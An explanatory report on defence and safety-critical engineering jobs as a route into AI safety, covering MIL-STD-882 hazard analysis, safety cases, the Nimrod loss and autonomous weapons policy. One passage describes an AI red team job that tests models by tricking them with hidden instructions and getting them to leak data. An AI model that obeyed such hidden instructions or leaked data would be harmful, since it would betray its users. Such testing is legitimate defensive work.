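# Industry and defence jobs as a route into AI safety work

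## The jobs and the argument for taking them

Some engineers who worry about the dangers of advanced AI first spend a few years working on weapons, aircraft, self-driving cars, or AI models that their employer sells to armed forces. These are high-stakes deployed systems, meaning systems in use whose failure can kill people or cause large-scale damage. Supporters of this route into AI safety expect the work to teach a kind of carefulness that advanced AI will need and that few AI researchers have learned.

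That carefulness mostly consists of following procedures. Quality assurance means using planned activities such as reviews, tests, change control and traceability to give confidence that a product meets its requirements. Traceability is the ability to follow each requirement to the part of the design that meets it and the test that checks it. System safety is the engineering discipline of finding hazards in a whole system, including its people and organisation, and controlling them over the system's life. A hazard is a condition that could lead to death, injury or damage.

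### Who hires, and for what

Five kinds of employer offer this experience. Weapons makers, such as the American company Lockheed Martin, build missiles, fighter jets and naval systems. Defence AI firms, such as Helsing in Europe, build military products around AI from the start. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose models, and some have sold those models to armed forces. Civilian safety-critical industries include aviation, cars, medical devices and nuclear power. Government test offices check equipment before anyone relies on it, often through operational testing, in which typical users run the system in realistic conditions without the developers taking part.

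Lockheed Martin's *Senior System Safety Engineer* (2026) advertises a job in Manassas, Virginia, on a programme called the Mission Electronics Subsystem. Several partner companies build parts of the system, and each analyses the hazards of its own part. The engineer reviews those analyses and looks for risks that appear only where the parts meet. They also make sure that safety requirements exist, follow each one through to verification, and write up the hazard analyses for delivery. Applicants need experience with MIL-STD-882, the US Defense Department's standard for system safety, and must be able to get a Secret security clearance, which requires US citizenship. The company also prefers applicants who know the US Navy's undersea warfare, including sonar.

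Lockheed Martin's *AI Red Team Engineer* (2025) is a newer kind of job. A red team attacks a system for its owner to find weak points. This engineer tests AI models (for example, by tricking them with hidden instructions or getting them to leak data), the chips and firmware they run on, and the data fed into them. The engineer also builds automated testing tools for others to reuse. The job again requires US citizenship, but the clearance level is listed as "None", and the company says applicants don't need to be red teaming experts if they know one relevant field well. The base salary in the listed states is $128,200 to $225,975.

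Helsing's *(Senior) Systems Safety Engineer* role involves similar work to the Manassas job. The engineer runs hazard analyses under MIL-STD-882, manages safety requirements, takes part in audits and presents safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Helsing also wants the engineer to work to ARP4761A, an aviation industry guideline for civil aircraft. The advert states no citizenship or clearance requirement, but applicants may still be vetted.

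Lockheed Martin's *Safety Engineer Sr* (2026) advertises a post in the company's environment, safety and health team. The title sounds like a system safety job, but environment, safety and health ordinarily deals with injuries to staff and pollution at the plant. System safety deals with unintended harm from the product, such as a weapon that goes off in storage or a console that shows the crew the wrong thing. Other people decide whether the weapon should exist and where to aim it.

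### Where the engineer hopes to end up

Later safety work is work meant to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. It includes alignment research (getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want), model evaluation (finding out what a model can and will do), assurance, security, auditing and regulation. Some of it happens at frontier AI companies, and much of the rest at nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, such as METR and Apollo Research, and at government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

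The idea of taking one job for the sake of a later one is known as building career capital. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, has done the most to spread it among people worried about AI. *Which jobs put you in the best long-term position?*, from an earlier edition of the nonprofit's career guide, defines career capital as anything that puts a person in a better position to make a difference later. It divides this into skills, connections, credentials, character and "runway", which is how long someone could live on their savings. In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, co-founder Ben Todd listed only the first four. This report follows the shorter list and uses "career capital" to mean the skills, connections, credentials and character that a job gives a person for use in later jobs.

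80,000 Hours includes character, which covers integrity, honesty and good judgement, in career capital because colleagues influence one another. A job can therefore improve a person's skills while weakening their character, and any assessment of the career capital it offers has to include both effects.

People in this circle now routinely value a job mainly for what it leads to. In 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), the job board's manager announced that it would stop listing mid-career and senior roles in global health, animal welfare and climate change. It would keep the junior roles, in large part because people who take them may build skills for AI work. The manager admitted that this means valuing the roles differently from the organisations that post them. An engineer who joins a weapons maker in order to move into AI safety later is reasoning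 in the same way, though building weapons is very different from working for a global health charity.

### A joke about Lockheed Martin

An April Fools' joke helped spread the comparison between AI safety jobs and weapons jobs. On 1 April 2024, yanni kyriacos posted a mock advert titled "Apply to be a Safety Engineer at Lockheed Martin!" on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites that host much of the argument about AI risk. (Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good; 80,000 Hours grew out of it.) The advert mocked the AI industry by imitating the way an AI company recruits for its safety team, but with a weapons maker as the employer, which made the industry's usual assurances sound absurd.

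Several of the jokes refer to things that AI companies and their critics really argue about. The successful applicant will enjoy close ties with "our independent auditors, many of whom used to work at LM!" That joke is about how often the people who check AI companies used to work at one. For example, 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* mentions Jade Leung, who once led governance work at OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute. The page presents her as someone who put her experience at a frontier company to good use, but a cynic could see her career as an example of what the joke describes.

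According to another line, any "capabilities insights" the engineer comes across "will be kept from your colleagues". Capabilities are what an AI model is able to do, and the worry is that research meant to make models safer also makes them more powerful. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, an openly shared technique that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) describes it as a technique for controlling models that has arguably also sped up the whole field.

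The advert also calls for someone who can predict "with 100% accuracy" that they will never want to move to another part of the company. This mocks the assumption that people hired for safety stay in safety. 80,000 Hours says it has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing roles try out for other roles instead, so the move away from safety can start before someone is hired.

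The remaining jokes are quicker. Lockheed Martin will pass "the checks and balances we’ve helped Federal Governments develop", a dig at AI companies that help to write their own rules. Its chief executive "works extremely closely with the board", which looks like a reference to OpenAI, whose board fired Sam Altman in autumn 2023, only for Altman to return and replace the board. The salary is seven times what a nonprofit would pay. Applications close on 16 June 2026, "after which it will probably be too late", a nod to people who expect very powerful AI very soon. (Lockheed Martin posted the real Safety Engineer opening on 18 June 2026, two days after the deadline.)

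Like the advert, one of the comments under it is a joke. It recommends the Lockheed Martin job as a way to build career capital for a high-impact startup called Open Asteroid Impact, which does not exist. The startup's mock launch announcement, *That which does not kill us makes us stronger*, has the same date as the advert and describes a company that will bring asteroids down to Earth and mine them on the ground. The company is supposedly focused on safety and must therefore race to redirect asteroids before somebody more dangerous does. In *behind open asteroid impact*, linch later explained that the site satirises OpenAI and corporate approaches to safety in general. So the comment is no evidence that anyone in the discussion thought well of the route through Lockheed Martin, although another commenter did answer the advert seriously, arguing that some weapons work probably does a lot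 of good.

Williams (2026) has since made the satire's criticism in earnest, arguing in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to the AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI.

### The argument in five premises

The case for taking the job deserves the same seriousness. Spelled out, it runs as follows.

1. Work on high-stakes deployed systems teaches process and quality-assurance skills.
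2. Later safety work needs those skills and is short of them.
3. The engineer will in fact move to later safety work, with their judgement intact.
4. The harm they do in the meantime is smaller than the good they do afterwards.
5. No cleaner route teaches the same things.

If all five premises hold, the engineer should take the job. But someone who gave each premise a four-in-five chance, and treated them as independent, would put the chance that all five hold at about one in three.

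The postings partly support the claim about skills. An engineer who spends three years in the Manassas job will have tracked many requirements and argued about hazards with other companies' engineers. But Lockheed Martin and Helsing both want people who already know MIL-STD-882, so a machine-learning engineer with no background in safety, the very person the argument is meant to persuade, could not easily get either job. The red team job is easier to get, but it teaches attack and testing more than hazard analysis.

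It is harder to tell whether AI safety is short of such people. 80,000 Hours describes the risk-reducing roles at frontier companies as very hard to fill, including the role of designing and running a company's procedures for releasing models safely. That sounds like a job for someone from system safety. But 80,000 Hours says these roles are hard to fill because they require skill, experience and a thorough understanding of both AI and its risks, and working on a weapons programme provides at most the skill and experience.

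Leung is one example of someone who made the move, and 80,000 Hours gives another, Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project. Both came from a frontier AI company, and moving from there is a much shorter step than moving from a sonar programme. Examples like these also can't show how likely a move is, because they leave out everyone who meant to move and hasn't.

The comparison of harm and good depends partly on how many years of safety work would follow the job. Todd told The Cognitive Revolution that a year spent becoming 20% more productive is made up after four or five years, since the person gives up one year's work and gains a fifth of a year's work in each year that follows. By the same arithmetic, an engineer who spends three years at a weapons maker and then has five years of useful safety work ahead would have to become 60% more productive to make up the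 lost time, without counting any harm done by the job. The 80,000 Hours job board manager thinks it quite plausible that AI will transform the world within five years. Todd suggests planning over five or ten years, and with ten years the required gain falls to 30%, which looks more achievable.

For a weapons maker in particular, the last premise is the hardest to defend. Helsing asks for a civil aviation guideline by name, so a company that builds passenger aircraft ought to be able to teach at least that part of the job. Someone could also start on AI safety work directly. 80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful*, from the new edition of its career guide, lists six kinds of role that build career capital quickly, and one is to start on something impactful right away and learn by doing it. The defence route can offer a clearance and contacts among the people who buy and test military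 AI. These would help someone who wants to work on military AI policy, but would be much less useful for alignment research.

### The verdict of 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours' overall recommendation on working at frontier AI companies is "it's complicated". 80,000 Hours first published this recommendation in June 2023, after surveying people it regards as experts, and made substantial updates in August 2024. The updated version was still in place in September 2026. Todd gave the same answer, almost word for word, in the May 2026 interview. In its new career guide, 80,000 Hours calls whether to join a frontier AI company "a more difficult question" than whether to join a startup that applies existing AI.

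80,000 Hours thinks a job at one of these companies is the best thing some people could do, provided the job aims directly at reducing catastrophic risk through work on alignment, security, or the procedures for releasing models. Most other jobs there, from scaling up models to marketing, mainly help the company go faster, and 80,000 Hours advises readers to avoid them unless they trust the leadership enough to "feel awesome" about it. It also wants anyone who joins to be willing to quit.

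Todd traces much of the disagreement to how likely people think catastrophe is. Those who think it very likely, and alignment research hopeless, want an indefinite pause and see no point in joining. Those who expect humanity to avoid catastrophe, and want to improve the odds, are much keener to join. He also told The Cognitive Revolution that people should question their motives when they conclude that the most impactful job for them is at a famous, fast-growing company that pays well.

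All of that concerns jobs that reduce risk directly. For a harmful job taken only for career capital, the answer is much closer to no. 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* advises against, by default, any career that directly causes significant harm, even for the greater good. The organisation's earlier career guide does not recommend harmful roles as a way to gain career capital, though it notes that some experts disagree. In a footnote to its 2023 review, 80,000 Hours considers almost the same argument as the one above, that someone might take a slightly harmful role now to gain connections and skills that let them do more good later. It is wary of this reasoning because people can use it to justify unethical acts, and it urges them to look hard for somewhere else to learn the same things. But it does not rule the argument out, because it thinks a flat ban would be "too extreme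 and dogmatic".

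## How engineers find and control hazards in a dangerous system

Lockheed Martin and Helsing want safety engineers who know MIL-STD-882, so that standard is a fair guide to what the job would teach. The Department of Defense published the E edition in May 2012 as *System Safety* (2012). A light revision, Change 1, followed in September 2023 as the US Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). DeLuca reported in slides from 2024 that a working group had found 62 gaps in the E edition, so an F edition may come. But in May 2026 the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, an Air Force test centre, still based its own safety rules on 882E Change 1 in *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026).

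The process has eight steps. Engineers write down their approach, list the hazards, assess the risk of each, think of ways to reduce it, use the best ones and check that they work. Then someone with the authority to do so accepts the remaining risk, and the engineers monitor the system for as long as it is in use.

The contract determines how much of this an engineer does. If it only cites the standard, the company has to follow only the definitions and general requirements. The detailed tasks, including most of the specific kinds of hazard analysis, apply only if the government writes each one into the contract. Two people who have both "worked to 882" may therefore have had very different training.

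Suppose a drone has to stay inside a permitted area because there are people outside it. Two identical channels keep it there. Each has its own satellite receiver and computer, with the same software and map, and can turn the drone back on its own. On any flight, each channel has a 0.001 chance of failing. Assume, pessimistically, that a drone that leaves the area kills somebody.

### Listing the hazards

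Engineers look for hazards in the hardware, the software, the connections between parts, the people who use the system and the place where they use it. They also look at past accidents with similar systems. Their list of hazards has to cover the system's whole life, so the drone's list includes a battery fire in storage as well as anything that goes wrong in flight. Each hazard goes into a tracking system that both the company and the government can open. Each entry records the possible accident, the risk scores, the controls, the proof that the controls work, and who accepted the remaining risk.

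Engineers at the Arnold Engineering Development Complex must separate the hazard from its causes and effects in each entry, and they can't describe it with vague words such as "unsafe". A reviewer who knows little or nothing about the system must be able to follow the analysis. Engineers should avoid naming a single component as the hazard, and they can't leave a hazard out just because they have no number for it.

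"Receiver fault" would be a poor entry for the drone, since a team could fix the receiver, close the entry and never think about the map. "Drone flying under power outside the permitted area" is better because it covers every cause. This part of the job trains people to describe a danger precisely before they try to fix it.

### Looking for causes

Failure modes and effects analysis, or FMEA, works from the bottom up. The engineer takes each part in turn, lists the ways it could fail, and traces how each failure would affect the whole system. For the drone, the engineer might write in one row that receiver A freezes, channel A loses track of the drone's position, channel B turns the drone back, and nobody is in danger.

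FMEA is good at finding single points of failure. If both channels drew power through one cable, the row for that cable would stand out. But the method considers failures one at a time, so a system with a backup for everything passes almost every row. The Arnold centre recommends FMEA only alongside another technique. FMEA mostly trains patience, because the engineer has to check the dull parts as carefully as the interesting ones.

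A fault tree works from the top down. The engineer starts with the bad outcome, asks what could directly cause it, and then asks the same about each cause. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur together, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough alone. Where the causes are independent, the engineer multiplies the probabilities under an AND gate. The drone escapes if channel A and channel B both fail, which gives

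0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or one escape in a million flights.

That answer is only as good as the assumption of independence. The two channels have the same model of receiver, the same code and the same map, so a jammer or a software bug could knock out both at once. Engineers call this common-cause failure. Suppose that 5% of failures strike both channels together. The chance of an escape is then

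(0.05 × 0.001) + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.00005,

which is about one flight in 20,000, some fifty times worse than the first answer. The second channel has made the drone about twenty times safer than a single channel would, when the simple tree promised a factor of a thousand.

Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the shared failures. Adding a third identical channel would hardly help, because whatever disables two copies will probably disable three. Working through a few cases like this makes people suspicious of backups that resemble what they back up. They won't learn this from a fault tree alone, because it contains only the causes that somebody thought to include.

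FMEA and fault trees also share a blind spot because both look for things that break. In the *STPA Handbook*, Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, describes accidents that come from unsafe interactions between components and can happen even when no component has failed. She developed STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to find these interactions as well as failures.

John Thomas (2018), who wrote the handbook with Leveson, uses a crash to teach the idea. In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a crosswind, on a wet runway. The braking software relied on two signs that the plane was down: at least 6.3 tons of weight on each main landing gear strut, and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. One side touched down first, and the wheels slid over the water instead of spinning up, so the reverse thrusters did not deploy for nine seconds. By then the plane was 1,525 metres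 down a 2,800-metre runway. Two people died and 51 were seriously injured. The software had worked as its designers intended. Airbus later lowered the weight threshold to 2 tons.

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) describes the method in four steps. First, the team decides which losses it wants to prevent and which hazards could lead to them. It then draws the control structure, a diagram showing who or what gives commands, what they control, and what feedback they receive. Next, it identifies when each command would be dangerous. Finally, it works out how those dangerous situations could arise.

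*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) describes four ways a command can be dangerous. With the drone's "turn back" command, the channel may never send it, or may send it when turning would steer the drone into a mast. It may also send the command too late to stop a tailwind from carrying the drone over the boundary, or end the turn while the drone is still pointing at the boundary.

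The last step often reveals a mismatch between the world and what Thomas calls the controller's process model, its stored picture of the thing it controls. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose computer switches off a thruster in mid-air because its data wrongly show that the craft has landed. The drone would have a similar problem if someone redrew the permitted area and nobody loaded the new map. Both channels would work perfectly and hold the drone inside the old boundary, above people's heads. Neither an FMEA of the parts nor a fault tree built from the two channels' breakdowns would include this case.

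STPA has gaps too. It produces no probabilities, and the Arnold centre requires a severity and a probability in every hazard analysis, so an engineer there couldn't submit an STPA alone. The centre does suggest considering STPA for software and control systems. The results also depend on the diagram. If the team leaves out the person who loads the maps, it will probably miss the old map too. Still, engineers learn from STPA to ask what happens when everything works as designed, which they rarely learn from the older methods.

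### Scoring the risk

In the standard, risk combines how severe an accident would be with how likely it is. Severity has four levels. A Catastrophic accident could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. A Critical accident could cause a permanent partial disability, injuries that put at least three people in hospital, or a loss of at least $1 million. A Marginal accident could cause an injury that makes someone miss at least a day of work, or a loss of at least $100,000. Anything less severe is Negligible.

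The table puts severity together with probability. The numerical ranges are the standard's optional examples, and programmes can define their own.

| Probability level | Example range | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | 0.1 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B Probable | 0.01 to 0.1 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C Occasional | 0.001 to 0.01 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
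| D Remote | 0.000001 to 0.001 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E Improbable | below 0.000001 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| F Eliminated | cannot happen | none | none | none | none |

The drone's hazard is Catastrophic, since somebody could die. Its probability level depends on the period the team chooses. Per flight, the chance of an escape is 0.000001 if the channels are independent and 0.00005 with the shared failures. Both fall in the Remote band, so the team would rate the risk Serious even if it missed the shared failures. Over a working life of 500 flights, the chance is about 0.0005 if the channels are independent, which is still Remote and Serious. With the shared failures it is about 0.025, or one drone in forty, which is Probable and High.

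An engineer could lower a hazard's risk score by quoting the probability per flight rather than over a longer period. The Arnold centre treats a probability as meaningless without a stated period of exposure, and requires engineers to write that period down. Scoring risks under rules like this trains people to state their assumptions, including the convenient ones.

The matrix's highest severity category, Catastrophic, starts at one death, so an accident that kills one person falls in the same column as one that kills a million. An engineer coming from this work would need a different scale for the worst risks from advanced AI.

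### Choosing controls

With the drone's risk at High, the engineers look for ways to bring it down. The standard ranks five kinds of control, from most to least effective:

1. Choose a design that doesn't have the hazard. The drone could carry a battery too small to take it as far as the nearest people.
2. Change the design so that an accident is less likely or less severe. The team could make the drone lighter, or give channel B a different receiver and separately written software.
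3. Add a device that interrupts the accident, such as a separate cut-off that stops the motors at the boundary.
4. Add a warning, such as an alarm that tells the operator the drone is close to the line.
5. Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

For Catastrophic and Critical hazards, engineers should avoid relying on the fifth kind alone. They also can't record a hazard as eliminated because of training or warnings. The Arnold Engineering Development Complex estimates the chance of human error in safety-critical work at between 0.001 and 0.1, so a hazard controlled mainly by a person doing the right thing can't be rated less likely than Occasional. In the table above, a Catastrophic hazard rated Occasional is a High risk, so under the Complex's rule, giving the operator a stop button wouldn't lower the drone's risk rating.

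Making the two channels different from each other is better, but to bring the drone back to Remote over 500 flights, the team would have to cut shared failures from 5% of all failures to about 0.1%. It would be very hard to prove that two receivers and two programs are that different. The smaller battery requires only some measurements of range and wind. Engineers who learn to start at the top of the list get used to asking whether the dangerous thing has to be there at all.

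*Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) points out that MIL-STD-882E offers little on which specific measures suit which level of risk, and proposes using ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, in military work. If the car standard fits military projects, an engineer could presumably learn a good part of how to find and control hazards at a car company.

### How much control the software has

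Engineers can reasonably give a receiver a failure rate such as 0.001, because receivers break and people keep records of the failures. A figure like this is much less reliable for software. Each program is more or less unique, so engineers can't work out its chance of failing from the history of other programs. They also can't establish a very low failure rate by testing, because that would take an impractical number of trials.

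The standard therefore has engineers ask how much control the software has. It defines five categories:

- Autonomous software controls dangerous hardware, with no assured way for anything else to step in before an accident.
- Semi-autonomous software also controls dangerous hardware, but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to act.
- Redundant fault-tolerant software issues commands that something or someone else must complete, with independent safeguards against each hazardous condition.
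- Influential software gives people information for their decisions, but they don't need to act on it to avoid an accident.
- Software with no safety impact does none of these things.

Engineers combine the category with the severity of the possible accident to get a criticality index from 1 to 5, which sets the minimum amount of safety work. At index 1, the team must analyse the requirements, the architecture, the design and the code, and run in-depth safety tests. At index 2, it can skip the code analysis, and at index 3, it can skip the design analysis too. At index 4, it only has to run safety tests. At index 5, no further safety work is needed once a safety engineer has agreed that the software doesn't affect safety.

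The drone's boundary software acts alone and could kill someone, so it gets index 1. Its two channels don't make it redundant, because redundancy counts only if the safeguards are independent, and both channels run the same program. A manager who was short of time would therefore be wrong to cite them as a reason to lower the index to 2 and save the team from going through the code. The standard's optional guidance leads to a similar result by counting the independent safeguards that remain after a software defect occurs. If none remain against a Catastrophic or Critical accident, the risk is High. If one remains, it is Serious. A bug in the shared code would leave none, so the drone's risk is High.

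A programme can still skip the work, but if the index 1 tasks are incomplete, the team must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The programme manager must then decide, in writing, whether to pay for the missing work or ask someone to accept a High risk. This part of the job teaches engineers to match their effort to the authority they give a machine, and to treat missing evidence as a risk.

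### Getting someone to accept what remains

Before anyone signs, the engineers have to check that each control is in place and that it works. They can confirm that the drone has the smaller battery by looking inside, but they need analysis and flight tests to show that the battery will run out before the drone reaches anyone, even with a tailwind.

A named official then accepts the remaining risk, before the system exposes anyone to it. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020) sets out who that is. The programme manager can accept Medium and Low risks. A Serious risk goes up to the programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes. A High risk goes to the top acquisition official of the military service or of the whole department. For Serious and High risks, a representative of the people who will use the system must formally agree first. The instruction still appears,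 unchanged, in the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, a list with entries up to August 2026. (The Pentagon now calls itself the Department of War.)

Noticing that 5% of the drone's failures are shared moves the decision up to a more senior person. That is useful, but it also gives the people running a programme a reason to overlook shared failures.

The standard defines an acceptable risk as one that the appropriate official is willing to accept without further controls. It sets no maximum number of deaths per flight. Some organisations add their own limits. At the Arnold centre, for example, engineers may not submit an analysis that leaves a High risk to people. Without such limits, the main safeguard is that an official must sign to accept the risk, which offers little protection if the official is under too much pressure to refuse.

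Accepting a risk doesn't settle it permanently. Forbes (2015), in slides for the US Air Force, explains that when engineers find a new or worse hazard in a system already in use, the appropriate official must accept the risk immediately or the service has to stop using the system. High risks are the hard cases, because the official is very senior and a whole fleet may be waiting for the decision. Engineers who have been through this learn to write for a busy official and to leave the decision to them.

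### The safety case

Helsing wants its engineers to present safety cases, which organise much the same material so that a critic can challenge it. A safety case contains a claim, an argument and evidence, and a properly prepared one also includes rebuttals.

The claim should be narrow. For the drone, it might be that the chance of killing anyone outside the permitted area is below one in a thousand over the drone's working life, provided it flies only at one named site, with the small battery and a particular version of the software. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Here it is that the battery can't carry the drone to the nearest house in any wind the rules allow it to fly in, and that the two channels should turn it back long before that. The evidence includes battery tests, wind records, flight tests and the analysis of the code.

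A rebuttal is a reason the claim could be false even if all the evidence is sound. For example, people might walk across the empty ground between the boundary and the houses, or a mechanic might fit a bigger battery. The engineers have to answer each rebuttal or narrow the claim. They could prevent the battery swap with a connector that fits only the small battery. To protect people on the ground, they might need a fence or a rule against flying when anyone is there, although a rule is the weakest kind of control.

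Looking for rebuttals trains people to argue against their own work. That is probably the most valuable habit in this process and also the easiest to fake. Some AI developers now write safety cases for frontier models, so the format is at least familiar in AI safety.

### Everyday habits

Most working days involve none of these big documents. They go on keeping the analysis true while other people change the system.

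Traceability is a large part of finding and controlling hazards, as it is in Lockheed Martin's Manassas job. In safety work, engineers start from each hazard and link it to the requirements that control it and the tests of those requirements, so when a test fails, they can see which hazard is unresolved again.

Change control protects those links. Suppose the drone's battery goes out of production and a buyer orders a replacement that holds a third more charge. The new battery removes the drone's best safety control, though the buyer sees it as an improvement. Under change control, the safety engineer sees the order before anyone fits the battery. The Arnold Engineering Development Complex requires engineers to revise a hazard analysis, and get it approved again, whenever its subject changes. Approvals also expire after one year for a High risk, two years for a Medium and three for a Low.

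In an independent review, someone outside the team checks the work. The standard's guidance suggests independent reviews of design, code, safety and test results. For some large programmes, the Department of Defense also sends a separate team to assess technical risk, whose members should come from outside the programme office and the chain of command above it. Engineers who have been on both sides of a review learn to write down their reasons and to ask other people for theirs.

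Near-miss reporting covers events that could easily have become accidents. Suppose the drone's log shows both channels losing their position for two seconds in the middle of the permitted area. Nobody was in danger, and the flight looks like a success, but the log is the first real evidence of how often the channels fail together. The team needs that rate to decide whether the risk is Serious or High, and would lose this evidence if it recorded only accidents.

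### When the process becomes paperwork

People can fill in every form and still miss a fatal hazard, as happened with the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230. On 2 September 2006, the reconnaissance aircraft caught fire in the air over Helmand Province, Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributes the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

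*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of the official inquiry, records that BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team drew up a safety case for the aircraft, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, a summary of the inquiry by the consultancy Risktec, adds that the work took four years and that earlier incidents should have served as a warning.

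Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes Haddon-Cave calling the Nimrod's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that it was full of errors and missed the main dangers. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and writing the safety case had become a box-ticking exercise for them.

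Even with the shared failures, 39 drones in 40 would finish their 500 flights without ever leaving the permitted area. Almost every team would have a clean record and be tempted to treat it as proof that their drone was "safe anyway".

Defenders of safety cases can reasonably cite Haddon-Cave's own judgement that one written with proper skill, care and attention would have found the Nimrod's fire risk and prevented the loss. The British government tried to make such careful work more likely. According to the UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009), its response included a new military aviation authority, changes to how the ministry managed airworthiness, and attention to its relationship with industry.

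The reply is convincing, but it doesn't explain how anyone can tell good work from bad before an accident. The Nimrod's manufacturer, its customer and an independent adviser were all involved in its safety case, and all three missed the danger. It isn't clear that another layer of checking would have helped. INCOSE's *System Safety Working Group*, part of a professional body for systems engineers, warns that in some heavily regulated industries safety management has become an extra layer on top of the engineering, which raises costs and may even make systems less safe. It calls for safety to be part of the design from the start.

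The choice of team therefore matters a lot for someone who takes one of these jobs to learn carefulness. An engineer could spend four years on a document like the Nimrod safety case and learn bad habits, even if the work looks impressive on a CV. Before accepting an offer, a candidate would do well to ask the team when a hazard analysis last changed the design or stopped a flight.

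## How high-stakes AI is tested and watched in use

An engineer can calculate that a drone will leave its permitted area about once in 20,000 flights, but checking that figure requires flying the drone. Testing happens in stages, and people outside the development team do more of it as the system gets closer to use.

### From the developers' tests to the field

Developers test the system first. They run the software in simulation, try parts on a bench and fly prototypes over an empty range with their own engineers at the controls. For an AI model, they also hold back some data during training and score the model on it afterwards. They test to find and fix faults, so the system keeps changing, and many of their results come from versions that no longer exist.

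Operational testing starts once the design has settled, with soldiers at the controls instead of the developers' engineers. Testers check whether the people and the machine can do the job together. A drone whose boundary alarm goes off in every gust of wind could pass all its developer tests and still fail here, because operators get tired of the noise and switch the alarm off. Many weapons also go through live-fire testing, in which testers use real munitions to see whether a weapon destroys its target or a vehicle protects its crew.

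Once the military fields the system, users report faults, engineers read the logs, and someone needs the authority to take it out of service. With AI, engineers should also check that the inputs still resemble those used in testing. A model that learned to recognise trucks on desert roads may do badly in snow without any sign of a fault.

In the United States, the armed services run most operational tests themselves. A separate Pentagon office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees them and reports directly to the defense secretary and Congress. This arrangement separates the people who judge a weapon from those whose careers depend on delivering it. According to an August 2026 letter on behalf of members of both armed services committees (Office of Senator Warren, 2026), Congress created DOT&E in 1983 after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the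 Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests.

Testers often arrive late, though. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the policies governing most weapons spending largely left out involving testers early. According to the letter, the department had acted on none of the audit's 13 recommendations by August 2026.

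### What the rules on autonomous weapons require

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from November 2012 and, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), was last updated in January 2023. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes the directive as covering weapons that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Whether a weapon is covered therefore depends on the human's role in choosing the target, not on what the machine looks like.

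The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That doesn't mean a person must approve every shot. Tests must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must also finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator before continuing. If the system changes after its first operational tests, engineers must retest it to make sure the change hasn't weakened a critical safety feature.

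Senior officials review most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as human-supervised systems that shoot down missiles heading for a ship. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the reviews when the military need is urgent. The 2023 rewrite lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to guide people through the process, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits.

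On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the defense secretary until 3 September to update the directive again and ordered a review every year after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending and argued for tighter definitions, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

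The harder dispute is over software that recommends targets and leaves the decision to a person. CSIS wants the definition to cover any software that can choose targets and direct weapons at them without further human involvement, whether or not it is part of a weapon. Members of the House Armed Services Committee would go further and extend the directive to mission planning and target selection in their version of the 2027 defence bill, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The Senate committee's version stresses human judgement and responsibility, but Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

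Britain's Ministry of Defence already has a broader policy, JSP 936, its November 2024 rulebook for dependable AI. It covers AI across defence from planning to disposal, including software that only gives advice. Each major part of the ministry must name a senior officer responsible for its use of AI. An engineer building software that recommends targets would therefore work under JSP 936 in Britain, but might never go through the Directive 3000.09 reviews in the United States. The British standard for human control is "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army professional development site.

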